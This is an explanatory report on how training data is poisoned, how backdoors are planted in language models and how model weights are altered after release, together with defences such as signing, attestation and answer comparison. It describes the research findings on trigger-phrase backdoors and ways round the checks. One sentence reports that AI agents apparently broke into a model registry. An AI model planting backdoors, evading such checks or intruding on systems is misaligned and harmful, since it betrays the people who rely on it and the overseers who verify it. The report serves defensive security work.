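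Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refuses a harmful request. They changed some of the refusals so that the model complied whenever a trigger phrase was present. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole set) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero with either of two common methods.

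Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than removed, because poisoning the preference data as well produced a strong attack. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean preference training. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and combining 0.5% of the refusals with 1% of the pairs gave 100%. With the other method, which first trains a separate model to score answers, neither kind of poison worked alone, but the two together worked in all but the smallest model. A vendor that checks its fine-tuning data and its preference data separately could therefore find each harmless and still ship a backdoored model.

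However, "deactivated" may be too strong a word. In these combined attacks the preference data was already poisoned, so the older backdoor never went through a complete clean stage before the new poison was added. One experiment put clean preference training between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned final stage, and the final stage did not restore the backdoor.

These opposite outcomes may arise because clean training removes a backdoor when the clean data covers the backdoored behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data is about harmful requests, so training on it teaches the model to refuse in the situations that the backdoor exploits. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it contains nothing about when to download a script. This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies states or tests it as a general rule. Hu and colleagues do suggest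 a narrower version, that clean conversations overwrite the imitated ones but do not correct a rule stated as fact.

The best support comes from the German-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The backdoor faded slowly when they continued training on ordinary clean text. They then trained on examples that directly opposed it, German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived later safety training while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not, as expected if the explanation is right.

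Clean data that doesn't cover the backdoored behaviour can evidently work too, if there is enough of it. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one backdoor for harmful requests with 100,000 clean examples that contained no harmful requests. Training on the right kind of task, meanwhile, may not remove a backdoor completely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents built on models that already contained a backdoor when the developer received them. Clean fine-tuning on programming tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Further training on such tasks with reinforcement learning left the rates at 20% and 8%.

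Zhan and colleagues also give an approximate formula for what one step of clean training does to a backdoor:

new backdoor error ≈ old backdoor error − *η* × (*G*b · *G*c)

The backdoor error is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output after the trigger. The gradients *G*b and *G*c list how fast the backdoor error and the error on clean data, respectively, rise as each weight increases. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the product of the two lists is positive, which happens when they mostly agree in sign, and weakens it if the product is negative. In the simple loan model, records without the rare job title contribute nothing to this product through the weight *v*, while an honest defaulter with the title makes it negative. Coverage could therefore be one reason clean training opposes a backdoor, though Zhan and colleagues do not describe it that way.

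The formula also includes the old backdoor error, so a backdoor that starts out stronger should last longer. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model in which clean training pushed for or against the backdoor by about the same amount. After fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors still worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. Initial strength may therefore be another explanation for the agent study's result. Hu and colleagues' backdoor may have survived because it was stronger, since it came from 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with a few dozen examples in Sanderson and colleagues' work. The two studies also planted different behaviours and poisoned different stages of training. Separating these causes would require an experiment that keeps the backdoor and the amount of clean data fixed and varies only what the clean data contains.

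The lender has little reason to count on later training to remove a backdoor. The vendor fine-tuned the assistant on a few thousand questions about lending, which would not cover a backdoor involving any other topic. The loan model relearns its backdoor every month because each retraining uses the same false records.

### Frontier-size models

The largest model these researchers trained from scratch on poisoned text had 13 billion parameters, and the largest they then put through complete agent training had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models, the most capable in use, as orders of magnitude larger. They expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because average attack success rose with model size throughout their main experiment. However, that trend covers only three fairly small model sizes, and it did not hold in their runs with less poison. Souly and colleagues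 leave open whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant for larger models. They cite an earlier finding that backdoors persist better in larger models, but the researchers in that study planted the backdoors after initial training.

Many commercial developers now also train differently from these experiments, giving extra weight to high-quality text late in the initial training. According to Hu and colleagues, nobody knows how this affects a backdoor. The experiments also tested only simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language, compliance with harmful requests, or one fixed command. None of these studies shows that poisoned web text can produce a coding assistant that writes a different hidden flaw into each program, which would be much harder to catch.

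## How a model's weights are altered after release

Poisoned data affects a model only through training, and the attacker can't be sure what the model will learn from it. Someone who can change the finished model avoids both problems.

The June loan model passes through several places before it makes a decision. The vendor saves the weights in its own storage, then copies the file to a model registry, a service that stores model files and distributes them to users. The lender's computers download the file from the registry. An engineer may convert it to another format, or compress it so that it runs on cheaper machines. Loading code then reads the weights into the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in large models, and they stay there until someone restarts the system or installs the July version. The assistant's language model also passed through a public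 registry, from which the vendor downloaded it before fine-tuning it.

### Replacing the file or taking over its name

An intruder who can write to the vendor's storage can replace the June file with another of the same name. The replacement has to score loans about as well as the original, or the first test would expose it. The easiest approach is therefore to copy the real model and change it slightly. If the intruder swaps the files before the vendor signs the release, the signature will be valid and all 40 lenders will install the altered model.

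An attacker can sometimes replace a model on a registry without altering the original file. Software usually requests a model by name, and the registry looks up the file assigned to that name. An attacker who steals the publisher's password can assign the name to a different file. Without the password, an attacker can open an account with a nearly identical name and wait for someone to mistype the original. If a publisher closes its account and the registry lets someone else claim the name, every script that still uses it will fetch the new owner's file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this last attack in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). The team re-registered abandoned publisher names on Hugging Face, a widely used public registry of models and datasets, and got its own models deployed through two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's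 Azure AI Foundry. Image datasets have the same weakness when the web domains they link to lapse.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration that put a language model altered to produce false statements on a public registry, where it looked just like the real one. A vendor can protect itself by requesting the exact version it tested, identified by its hash, but it then has to approve every correction from the publisher by hand.

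The registry is itself a target. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI concluded in an August technical report that a group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July. Anyone who downloads from a registry after a break-in needs to know whether the intruders changed a hosted file. A vendor can check this if it recorded the hash of its language model before 11 July and compares it with the hash of the file now on offer; otherwise it has to rely on the registry's investigation.

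Converting or compressing a model can change every weight, which gives an attacker another opportunity. Compression usually rounds the weights to fewer possible values. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5, for example, the nearly identical weights 0.23 and 0.27 become 0 and 0.5. In principle, an attacker who knows which rounding a customer will use can prepare a model that behaves normally until somebody compresses it. An attacker who can reach the machine that runs the conversion tool could also corrupt the tool. The compressed file has a new hash, so the lender can't check it against the one the vendor published for the original. It can only repeat the compression on a separate machine and compare the results. A mismatch wouldn't prove an attack, though. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that harmless failures in a model's pipeline can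 also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

### Further training and small add-ons

Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), fine-tune it and publish the result. In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested how little training it takes to make such a model dangerous. According to Digital Trends, citing a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to swap one set of JavaScript coding conventions for another, even when explicitly told not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to do this reliably. The process cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

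Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents of the earlier study. Those documents had to take effect among billions of tokens of clean text while a model trained from scratch, whereas Paxton-Fear controlled the entire fine-tuning of a finished model. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, where a few dozen poisoned examples were often enough, are a closer comparison. Digital Trends gives no success rate for Paxton-Fear's model and doesn't compare it with an unaltered copy, which would be useful because language models sometimes write insecure code without any poisoning.

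Her result is good evidence that the training itself is no longer much of an obstacle. But she altered her own copy, so the result does not show that an outsider can change a model somebody else already runs. A real attacker would have to persuade people to use his version, perhaps by making it better at a narrow task, such as reading loan documents, and advertising the test scores. If the vendor then fine-tuned it further, the backdoor might weaken without disappearing, as it did in the programming agents that Zhan and colleagues studied.

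The attacker doesn't even have to retrain all the weights. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes an experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a common method called LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of weights, *W*, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and trains two thin tables instead: *B*, with 1,000 rows and perhaps 8 columns, and *A*, with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The model then uses

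*W* + *B* × *A*

The two thin tables together contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original million. Developers often share such an add-on, called an adapter, as a small separate file. A vendor that checks the hash of its language model but not the hash of the adapter would miss a backdoor in the adapter.

Chaos Labs merged its adapter into the model by adding the product *B* × *A* to *W* and saving the result. The merged file has as many weights as the original, in the same arrangement. Its hash differs from the original's, but so does the hash of every honestly fine-tuned model.

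A backdoored model is most dangerous when other software acts on its output. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code remotely through a coding agent. The lender's assistant only answers questions, so a similar backdoor could mislead a loan officer but couldn't run code.

### Model files that run code when loaded

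Some file formats store a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and the loading software carries them out. An attacker can add commands that have nothing to do with the model. This requires no knowledge of neural networks and no trigger, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

Suppose an engineer at the vendor downloads a language model published by an attacker and opens it on a training server. Any code in the file runs with the engineer's permissions, which may give access to the repayment records of all 40 lenders, the stored passwords and the June weights. The attacker can then use that code to replace the June file. On the lender's computers, such code could alter the weights in memory just after the lender's software had checked the file's hash.

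Newer formats for weights files hold only numbers and labels, so the files contain no code to run. But some models with unusual designs come with their own program files, which the loading software runs to build the model. Developers often allow this without reading the code. An attacker who alters those files can do damage even on a machine with no internet connection, for example by making the model memorise confidential records while the vendor fine-tunes it, then recovering them from the finished model.

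The Australian Signals Directorate's warning about malicious files on sharing platforms concerns this route. The simplest precautions are to insist on a file format that holds only numbers, and to open files in any other format on an isolated machine with no valuable data or passwords.

### Flipping bits in memory

A hash check on the stored file can't detect changes made while the model is running. One way to cause such changes is to exploit a physical weakness in memory chips.

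GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds or so. If a program opens one row many thousands of times between two refreshes, the neighbouring rows lose charge faster than usual. A cell that loses too much before its next refresh flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the row it damages.

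How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its position in the number. Many models store each weight in 16 bits. One bit, *s*, gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *e* between 0 and 31, and ten bits give a fraction *f* between 0 and 1,023. For ordinary values the weight is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has *s* = 0, *e* = 14 (01110 in binary) and *f* = 0. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight to about 0.5005. In the loan model, a weight of 32,768 would outweigh everything else in an applicant's file, but nobody would notice the change to 0.5005.

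In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. Opening a row about 12,300 times between refreshes flipped the most vulnerable cells. They found eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models. Two of the four fell on the first exponent bit and cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, the level expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two fell in the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

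These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each exposing a different weight to the flip. For one of the damaging flips, it took eight attempts on average to destroy nearly all the accuracy. Models with 32-bit weights suffered no serious harm, because none of the available flips fell on their first exponent bit.

The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, the victim's software had to reuse freed memory in a predictable way, and error correction had to be off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory. The damage is also conspicuous, since people would quickly notice a loan model that suddenly approved or declined everyone. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used flips in ordinary computer memory to plant backdoors, but their own attack only ruined accuracy.

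Two later papers from the same University of Toronto group removed some of these limits. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) aimed the flips at the tables that record which parts of GPU memory a program may use. By corrupting its own entries, the attacker's program gained permission to read and write everything in the card's memory. With that access, an attacker can choose which weights to change and what to change them to. Lin and colleagues also altered a single branch in the mathematical code that models run on, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. The researchers also took full control of the host computer, so the attack matters even to an organisation that does not share its GPUs.

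GPUBreach still assumed that error correction was off, which was the default on rented cards at two cloud companies the researchers checked. Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence.

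*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) then showed that error correction is not enough. By opening the memory rows next to their target more intensively, the researchers produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer and 758 for the strongest earlier attack. With so many flips, some blocks contain two or three. With error correction on, an A6000 suffered an error it could detect but not repair about once an hour, and each one put the card out of action until a reset. Three flips in one block can cause the correction to store a wrong value without warning. Lin and colleagues also gained control of memory they were not authorised to access while error correction was on.

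All four cards use GDDR6 memory. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA saw no bit flips from the same access patterns on cards with two other types of memory, including the A100's. The lender should therefore find out which cards its model runs on and whether strangers can run programs on them.

### Changing weights through the server's own hardware

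In October 2026 the hardware-security company Eclypsium demonstrated a way to change weights in memory without disturbing its cells. The method uses two small computers found in many data-centre servers. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart or repair a server remotely, even while it is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network traffic and some security work. Each runs its own software outside the server's operating system, where ordinary security programs don't monitor it.

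Eclypsium altered the weights of models running on an Nvidia platform in a demonstration that CNN reported in an article carried by Scripps News. One model then gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium says that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user sees no sign of it.

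The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing "the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium answered that the effect of these protections depends on how operators configure and use them. The two companies largely agree, but neither says how many data centres have the protections switched on, and the risk depends mostly on that.

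Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory directly, though the target is new. CNN gives no figures for how many weights Eclypsium changed or how the models performed on other questions, so it is hard to judge how well a tampered model would do on an ordinary test.

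Eclypsium's researchers had already shown that an attack could start on a DPU. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed the start-up check that should keep unauthorised software off Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, then used the DPU to attack its host server's memory. Nvidia promotes these devices as a security layer that attackers cannot tamper with, because it runs separately from the server it protects. That separation helps against an intruder who starts on the server, but not against one who starts on the DPU.

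Attackers may be able to get onto a management network fairly easily. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. About two thirds gave out data derived from a password before login, and Lava judged that an attacker could work out the password from roughly a third of those responses. Most of these machines may have nothing to do with AI, but Lava also tested two BMCs at a US company that rents out GPU servers and recovered both passwords.

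The controllers' software also has flaws. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's security team, reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. Criminals already use this kind of access. Lava found a ransom note on one exposed login page, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, according to Cyber Security News (2026). However, these are ordinary intrusions, and none of the reports mentions altered weights.

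### Access needed and evidence of real attacks

The table starts with the routes that need the least access.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| File that runs code on loading | A registry account and a user who opens the file | Real malicious files on public platforms |
| Backdoored model or adapter, perhaps under a look-alike name | A registry account and a user who adopts the model | Demonstrations, including PoisonGPT and Paxton-Fear's |
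| Takeover of a publisher's name | A stolen password or an abandoned name | Unit 42's demonstration with abandoned names on Hugging Face |
| Bit flips | A program on a GPU with vulnerable memory | Laboratory experiments |
| Server hardware | Network access to a BMC or DPU, and weak settings | Real BMC intrusions; altered weights only in Eclypsium's demonstration |
| Replacement in the vendor's storage, or a corrupted conversion tool | Write access inside the vendor | Insider sabotage of training at ByteDance, though not of a released model |

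The order of the middle rows is debatable. An attacker can rent time on a GPU with a credit card but can't easily choose whose model shares it. Breaking into a baseboard management controller (BMC) that has a guessable password takes less skill than any bit-flip attack.

The routes also differ in how many decisions they affect. An altered file in the vendor's storage reaches all 40 lenders and lasts until someone replaces it, so the route with the hardest access also affects the most decisions. A flipped bit affects one running copy, and reloading the clean file repairs it. Reloading does not fix a compromised BMC or DPU, because the attacker can keep access to it while the lender rebuilds everything above it, and then change the weights again.

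## How a customer can check which weights are running

When the July model arrives, the lender wants to know that the files are the ones the vendor released. A week later, it also wants to know that the weights in memory still match those files. Cryptographic signatures are a fairly good way to check the files until they are loaded. The weights in memory are harder to check, and a customer who only sends questions to a model on someone else's servers has no files to check.

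### Signing a model step by step

A model is usually a folder containing weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing such folders. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other tools can adopt. Version 1.1 of the tool followed in October 2025. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, said in OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026) that version 1.2 would be out soon.

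The vendor's tool computes a hash of every file, or of each section if a file is very large. It then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file name with its hash, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate small file, so the model doesn't change.

The lender's tool checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the files on its own disk, and compares them with the manifest. Suppose someone has replaced the tokenizer on the download server. These hashes are invented and cut to four characters, where a real one has 64:

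| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the lender computes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| Configuration | 9a07 | 9a07 |
| Tokenizer | c3e8 | 71b2 |

The tool rejects the whole model if it finds a single mismatch. If the intruder also writes 71b2 into the manifest, the vendor's signature no longer matches the manifest. He can sign the new manifest with his own key, which produces a valid signature, but not the vendor's. The lender therefore has to specify whose signature it expects, because the tool can't determine this itself. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the October release, notes that verification has no sensible default setting.

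The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that arrange a user's message before the model receives it. Many publishers sign the weights but not the templates, because developers keep editing the templates. Signing every file in the model's release and checking the signed files when the model runs would have blocked that attack.

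### The public log

A vendor can sign with a secret key, which it then has to guard for years. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a signing service that avoids long-lived keys. An employee or an automated build system logs in with, for example, a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate. The signing tool then signs the manifest and adds an entry to a public log that allows additions but not deletions. When the lender verifies the model, its tool also checks a proof that the entry is in the log.

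The log is mostly useful to the vendor. If a thief signs a model with the vendor's account, the log records it publicly, but someone at the vendor has to be watching for the entry. The log also doesn't show which registry a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed file looks identical whether it came from the vendor's registry or an unknown one.

### When to check, and what it costs

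*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. The lender should verify the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it.

Hashing a large model adds much less time if it is done during the download rather than afterwards. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the difference on a test server with 140 GB of data, about the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. These figures don't include checking the signature, which takes the same time whatever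 the size of the model.

Even a check just before loading can miss later changes to the files. Kliukovkin notes that other programs on the same server may be able to change the verified files in storage. If only the model-serving program restarts, it may reload the files without a new check.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A customer can't tell from a valid signature whether the model was poisoned before signing or whether the vendor is dishonest. The signature does make it harder for the vendor to deny later that it released the model, which helps in a dispute, but only after the damage is done.

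A stolen signing key is worse than no signature, because the lender's software will automatically accept any model the thief signs with it. Short-lived certificates reduce this danger, but a thief with access to the vendor's signing account can keep getting new ones.

A valid signature does not show that a model is the current version. Suppose the vendor found a backdoor in the May model and withdrew it. The May signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the download server can deliver the May model in July. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well as the signer, but treats protection against outdated versions as an open question.

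### Compressed copies

Customers often run a compressed copy of a model, which the original signature doesn't cover. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature only shows who made it. To check that the copy came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often outsiders could repeat the compression of a published model. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and kept the 198 that contained weights. By a generous count, the original weights and the calibration data used in compression were available for 148 of them. None recorded all the software and machine settings needed to repeat the compression reliably. GGUF has no field for those settings, so their absence is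 due more to the format than to careless publishers.

The settings matter because of rounding. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, some machines round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once at the end. This small difference can make the compression software choose another scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. In one comparison the two files differed, but their perplexity was 10.744 and 10.750, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The lender's hash check would fail even though the two models were of practically the same quality.

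Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the publisher's description. After they added the exact compression recipe and the right rounding setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 server. They also had to use the publisher's own calibration file, because recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different numbers.

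If a customer tolerates small differences, some changes to the weights can go undetected. In the paper's tests, up to about 0.2% of the weights could change at random without standing out from legitimate variation, and the statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. The lender is therefore better off demanding an exact match, which requires asking the vendor for the settings or for a signed compressed file made by the vendor.

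### How widely signing is used

No published figure seems to exist for the share of models that are signed in 2026. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Maruseac says Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, has built signing into its upload software. Red Hat's edition of the signing tool was still a technical preview in April 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026).

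Signature checking is less developed than signing. Maruseac describes automatic verification in PyTorch and similar frameworks as something for the future, and Kliukovkin reports that operators still have to set up checks by hand when they serve a downloaded model.

The last broad count is old and covers a different kind of signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that developers had signed about 0.1% of the 2 million changes to Hugging Face repositories in its 2023 sample, and that only 296 of those roughly 1,240 signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, but more than a quarter of those signatures failed verification, mostly because of expired or missing keys. Requiring a signature on every model would probably raise the share of signed models quickly, but it wouldn't make the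 signatures usable.

### Attestation

Attestation can help a customer whose model runs on someone else's computer. It is a statement, signed by the hardware, about what the machine has loaded, whereas a signature on a model's files covers only the files.

The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the result into a running total, called a measurement:

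new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next component)

Changing any component changes every later value, and software that loads afterwards can't restore the original value. When the lender asks for a report, it sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the main security settings. The lender checks the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the report contains its random number, and compares the measurement with the value expected for approved software. Without the random number, an attacker could change the machine and then replay an earlier report.

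If the vendor supplies the expected value, a match shows that the machine runs what the vendor says it should run. The lender gets stronger evidence if an independent auditor reads the source code, builds the software and calculates the value.

The hardware typically measures the system software, so that software has to hash the model file and include the hash in a signed report, which the lender compares with the manifest. A report that covers only the serving software would look the same with the June weights, the July weights or an attacker's. Large models run on a GPU, so the lender also needs a report about the GPU, and some proof that its questions go to the machine that produced the reports. The usual proof is the public key for the encrypted connection, included in the report.

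Setup mistakes can undo this protection even without a clever attack. A machine in debugging mode may let its operator read or change protected memory. The machine's report shows when this mode is on, but the customer's software has to check for it and reject the machine. Another common mistake is accepting outdated firmware with known flaws.

Researchers have also forged attestation reports. In *BadRAM* (2024), De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. The processor then used two addresses for the same piece of memory, which let the researchers fake the attestation of an AMD machine. AMD issued a firmware fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that sits between the processor and memory, and used it to extract Intel attestation keys. They showed that forged reports could also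 undermine NVIDIA's protection for AI work on GPUs.

These attacks generally require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside what their products defend against. Most criminals on the internet don't have that access, but the company that owns the server does. If a lender doubts its vendor or cloud provider, that company is the one it needs attestation to check.

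### Watching the weights after loading

Attestation normally describes what a machine loaded, so it can miss a later change in memory. Error-correcting memory repairs isolated bit flips and only modestly reduces speed and capacity, though the GPUThor attack got past it. It does not protect against a device or program that changes the weights through an ordinary write, because the memory then stores check bits that match the wrong number.

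Repeatedly hashing the loaded weights can catch both. The serving software often rearranges or rounds the weights as it loads them, in which case their hash in memory won't match the vendor's manifest. The lender therefore has to verify the files, load them, and immediately hash the loaded weights to get a reference for later checks.

Larger models take longer to check. If a processor core can hash 1 GB a second, a 2 GB loan model takes two seconds and a 140 GB language model takes 140 seconds, plus the time to copy the weights out of the GPU. Hourly checks are practical for the loan model. The lender makes about 420 decisions an hour, so an alteration could affect up to 420 decisions before the next hourly check, compared with 10,000 if the lender checks once a day.

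Checking a random sample of the weights is cheaper but works badly against small changes. If an attacker alters *m* blocks of memory and the lender checks a fraction *f* of all blocks, the chance of missing every altered block is about

(1 − *f*)^*m*

With 1,000 altered blocks, checking 0.3% of memory gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance, the lender has to check 26% of memory if ten blocks are altered and 95% if only one is. A single flipped exponent bit can ruin a model, so the lender may as well hash all of the memory to detect that attack.

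An attacker who controls the server can restore the correct weights just before each check, or change the checking program so that it always reports a match. Running the check from separate hardware helps, unless the attacker is already on that hardware, as in Eclypsium's demonstration. Hashing the weights also doesn't detect changes to the surrounding code, such as the altered branch in the GPUBreach experiment.

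### A customer who never holds the files

When the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers and the lender only sends it questions, the vendor can publish a signed manifest, but the lender can't check it against the weights that are running. If the vendor offers no attestation either, the lender can only look for signs of a different model in the assistant's answers.

A lender can easily check which weights a loan-scoring model is running. The lender keeps 1,000 old applications, resubmits them every week and compares the new scores with the earlier ones. The scores should agree to nearly the last decimal until the vendor announces an update.

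Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The lender has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose a borderline question gets "yes" in 100 of 200 attempts in June and in 120 of 200 in July. If the model hasn't changed, chance alone produces a typical difference of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 5 percentage points. The observed difference of 10 points is suspicious but not conclusive, and testing more questions would give the lender better evidence.

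*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a test for whole passages of text. The test compares how similar answers are within each batch with how similar they are across the two batches. It then shuffles the answers between the batches many times and counts how often a random split looks as different as the real one. With an average of ten answers per question and false alarms limited to 5%, the test detected the median kind of alteration 77.4% of the time. A lender with 25 questions would need about 250 queries to the live model.

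The test is cheap to run, but repeating it raises the chance of a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a lender that runs it every month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year if the weights never change. After each alarm, the lender can repeat the test with new queries before calling the vendor.

Real changes can also be harmless. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's own weights. They didn't show that anyone had attacked those services. A provider may compress a model to save money, and compression slightly shifts the word probabilities that the test measures. New standing instructions or a different answer filter can produce the same test result even if the weights are unchanged. The test doesn't identify the cause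 of a difference, so the lender still has to ask the vendor what changed.

A backdoor is likely to go undetected because none of the test questions contains its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find through queries alone. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the test questions and send them to an unaltered model, so the lender should mix them in with its staff's ordinary questions. If the vendor keeps its model secret, the lender can only compare the model's current answers with earlier ones, which may have come from an already compromised model.

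The checks cover different parts of the model's path from the vendor's storage to an answer:

| Check | Alterations it catches | Alterations it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash published beside the file | Damage in transfer; a changed file, if the published hash is intact | An intruder who replaces both file and hash |
| Signed manifest of all files | Any listed file changed between signing and the check | Poison before signing; a stolen key; a dishonest signer; an old signed version; changes after the check |
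| Repeating the compression | A compressed file that doesn't come from the signed original, if all settings are known | A compromised original; with unknown settings, a mismatch proves little |
| Attestation | Unapproved software at start-up; different weights, if the software measures them | Later changes in memory; reports forged with physical access |
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a block | Some larger groups of flips; ordinary writes by an intruder |
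| Repeated hashing of loaded weights | Any change to the weights that is present during a full check | Changes to code; weights restored before the check; a corrupted checking program |
| Comparing answers over time | Changes that noticeably affect ordinary answers | Most backdoors; very small changes; special treatment of test questions |

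## Finding poisoned data and backdoors, and removing them

A valid signature does not protect against poisoning that happened before the vendor signed the model. Defenders have to find the poisoned records in the training data or the backdoor in the finished model. The data is the easier place to start because people can read a bad record and delete it.

### Records of where data came from

A provenance record lists where a piece of training data came from, who supplied it, when it arrived and how it has changed since. For each loan record, the vendor would store the lender, the account that filed it, every later correction and a list of the monthly models trained on it.

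Other checks depend on these provenance details, although the details alone don't show which records are false. The vendor can compare default rates across lenders only if it knows which lender sent each record. If a lender reports a stolen account, the vendor can pull every record that account filed and see which models were trained on them. Without provenance, it would have to search 200,000 records a month for 200 false ones that look like the rest.

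Provenance is weaker for web text, and may be only an address and a download date. A developer that keeps the addresses can still remove every page collected from a site that turns out to be malicious.

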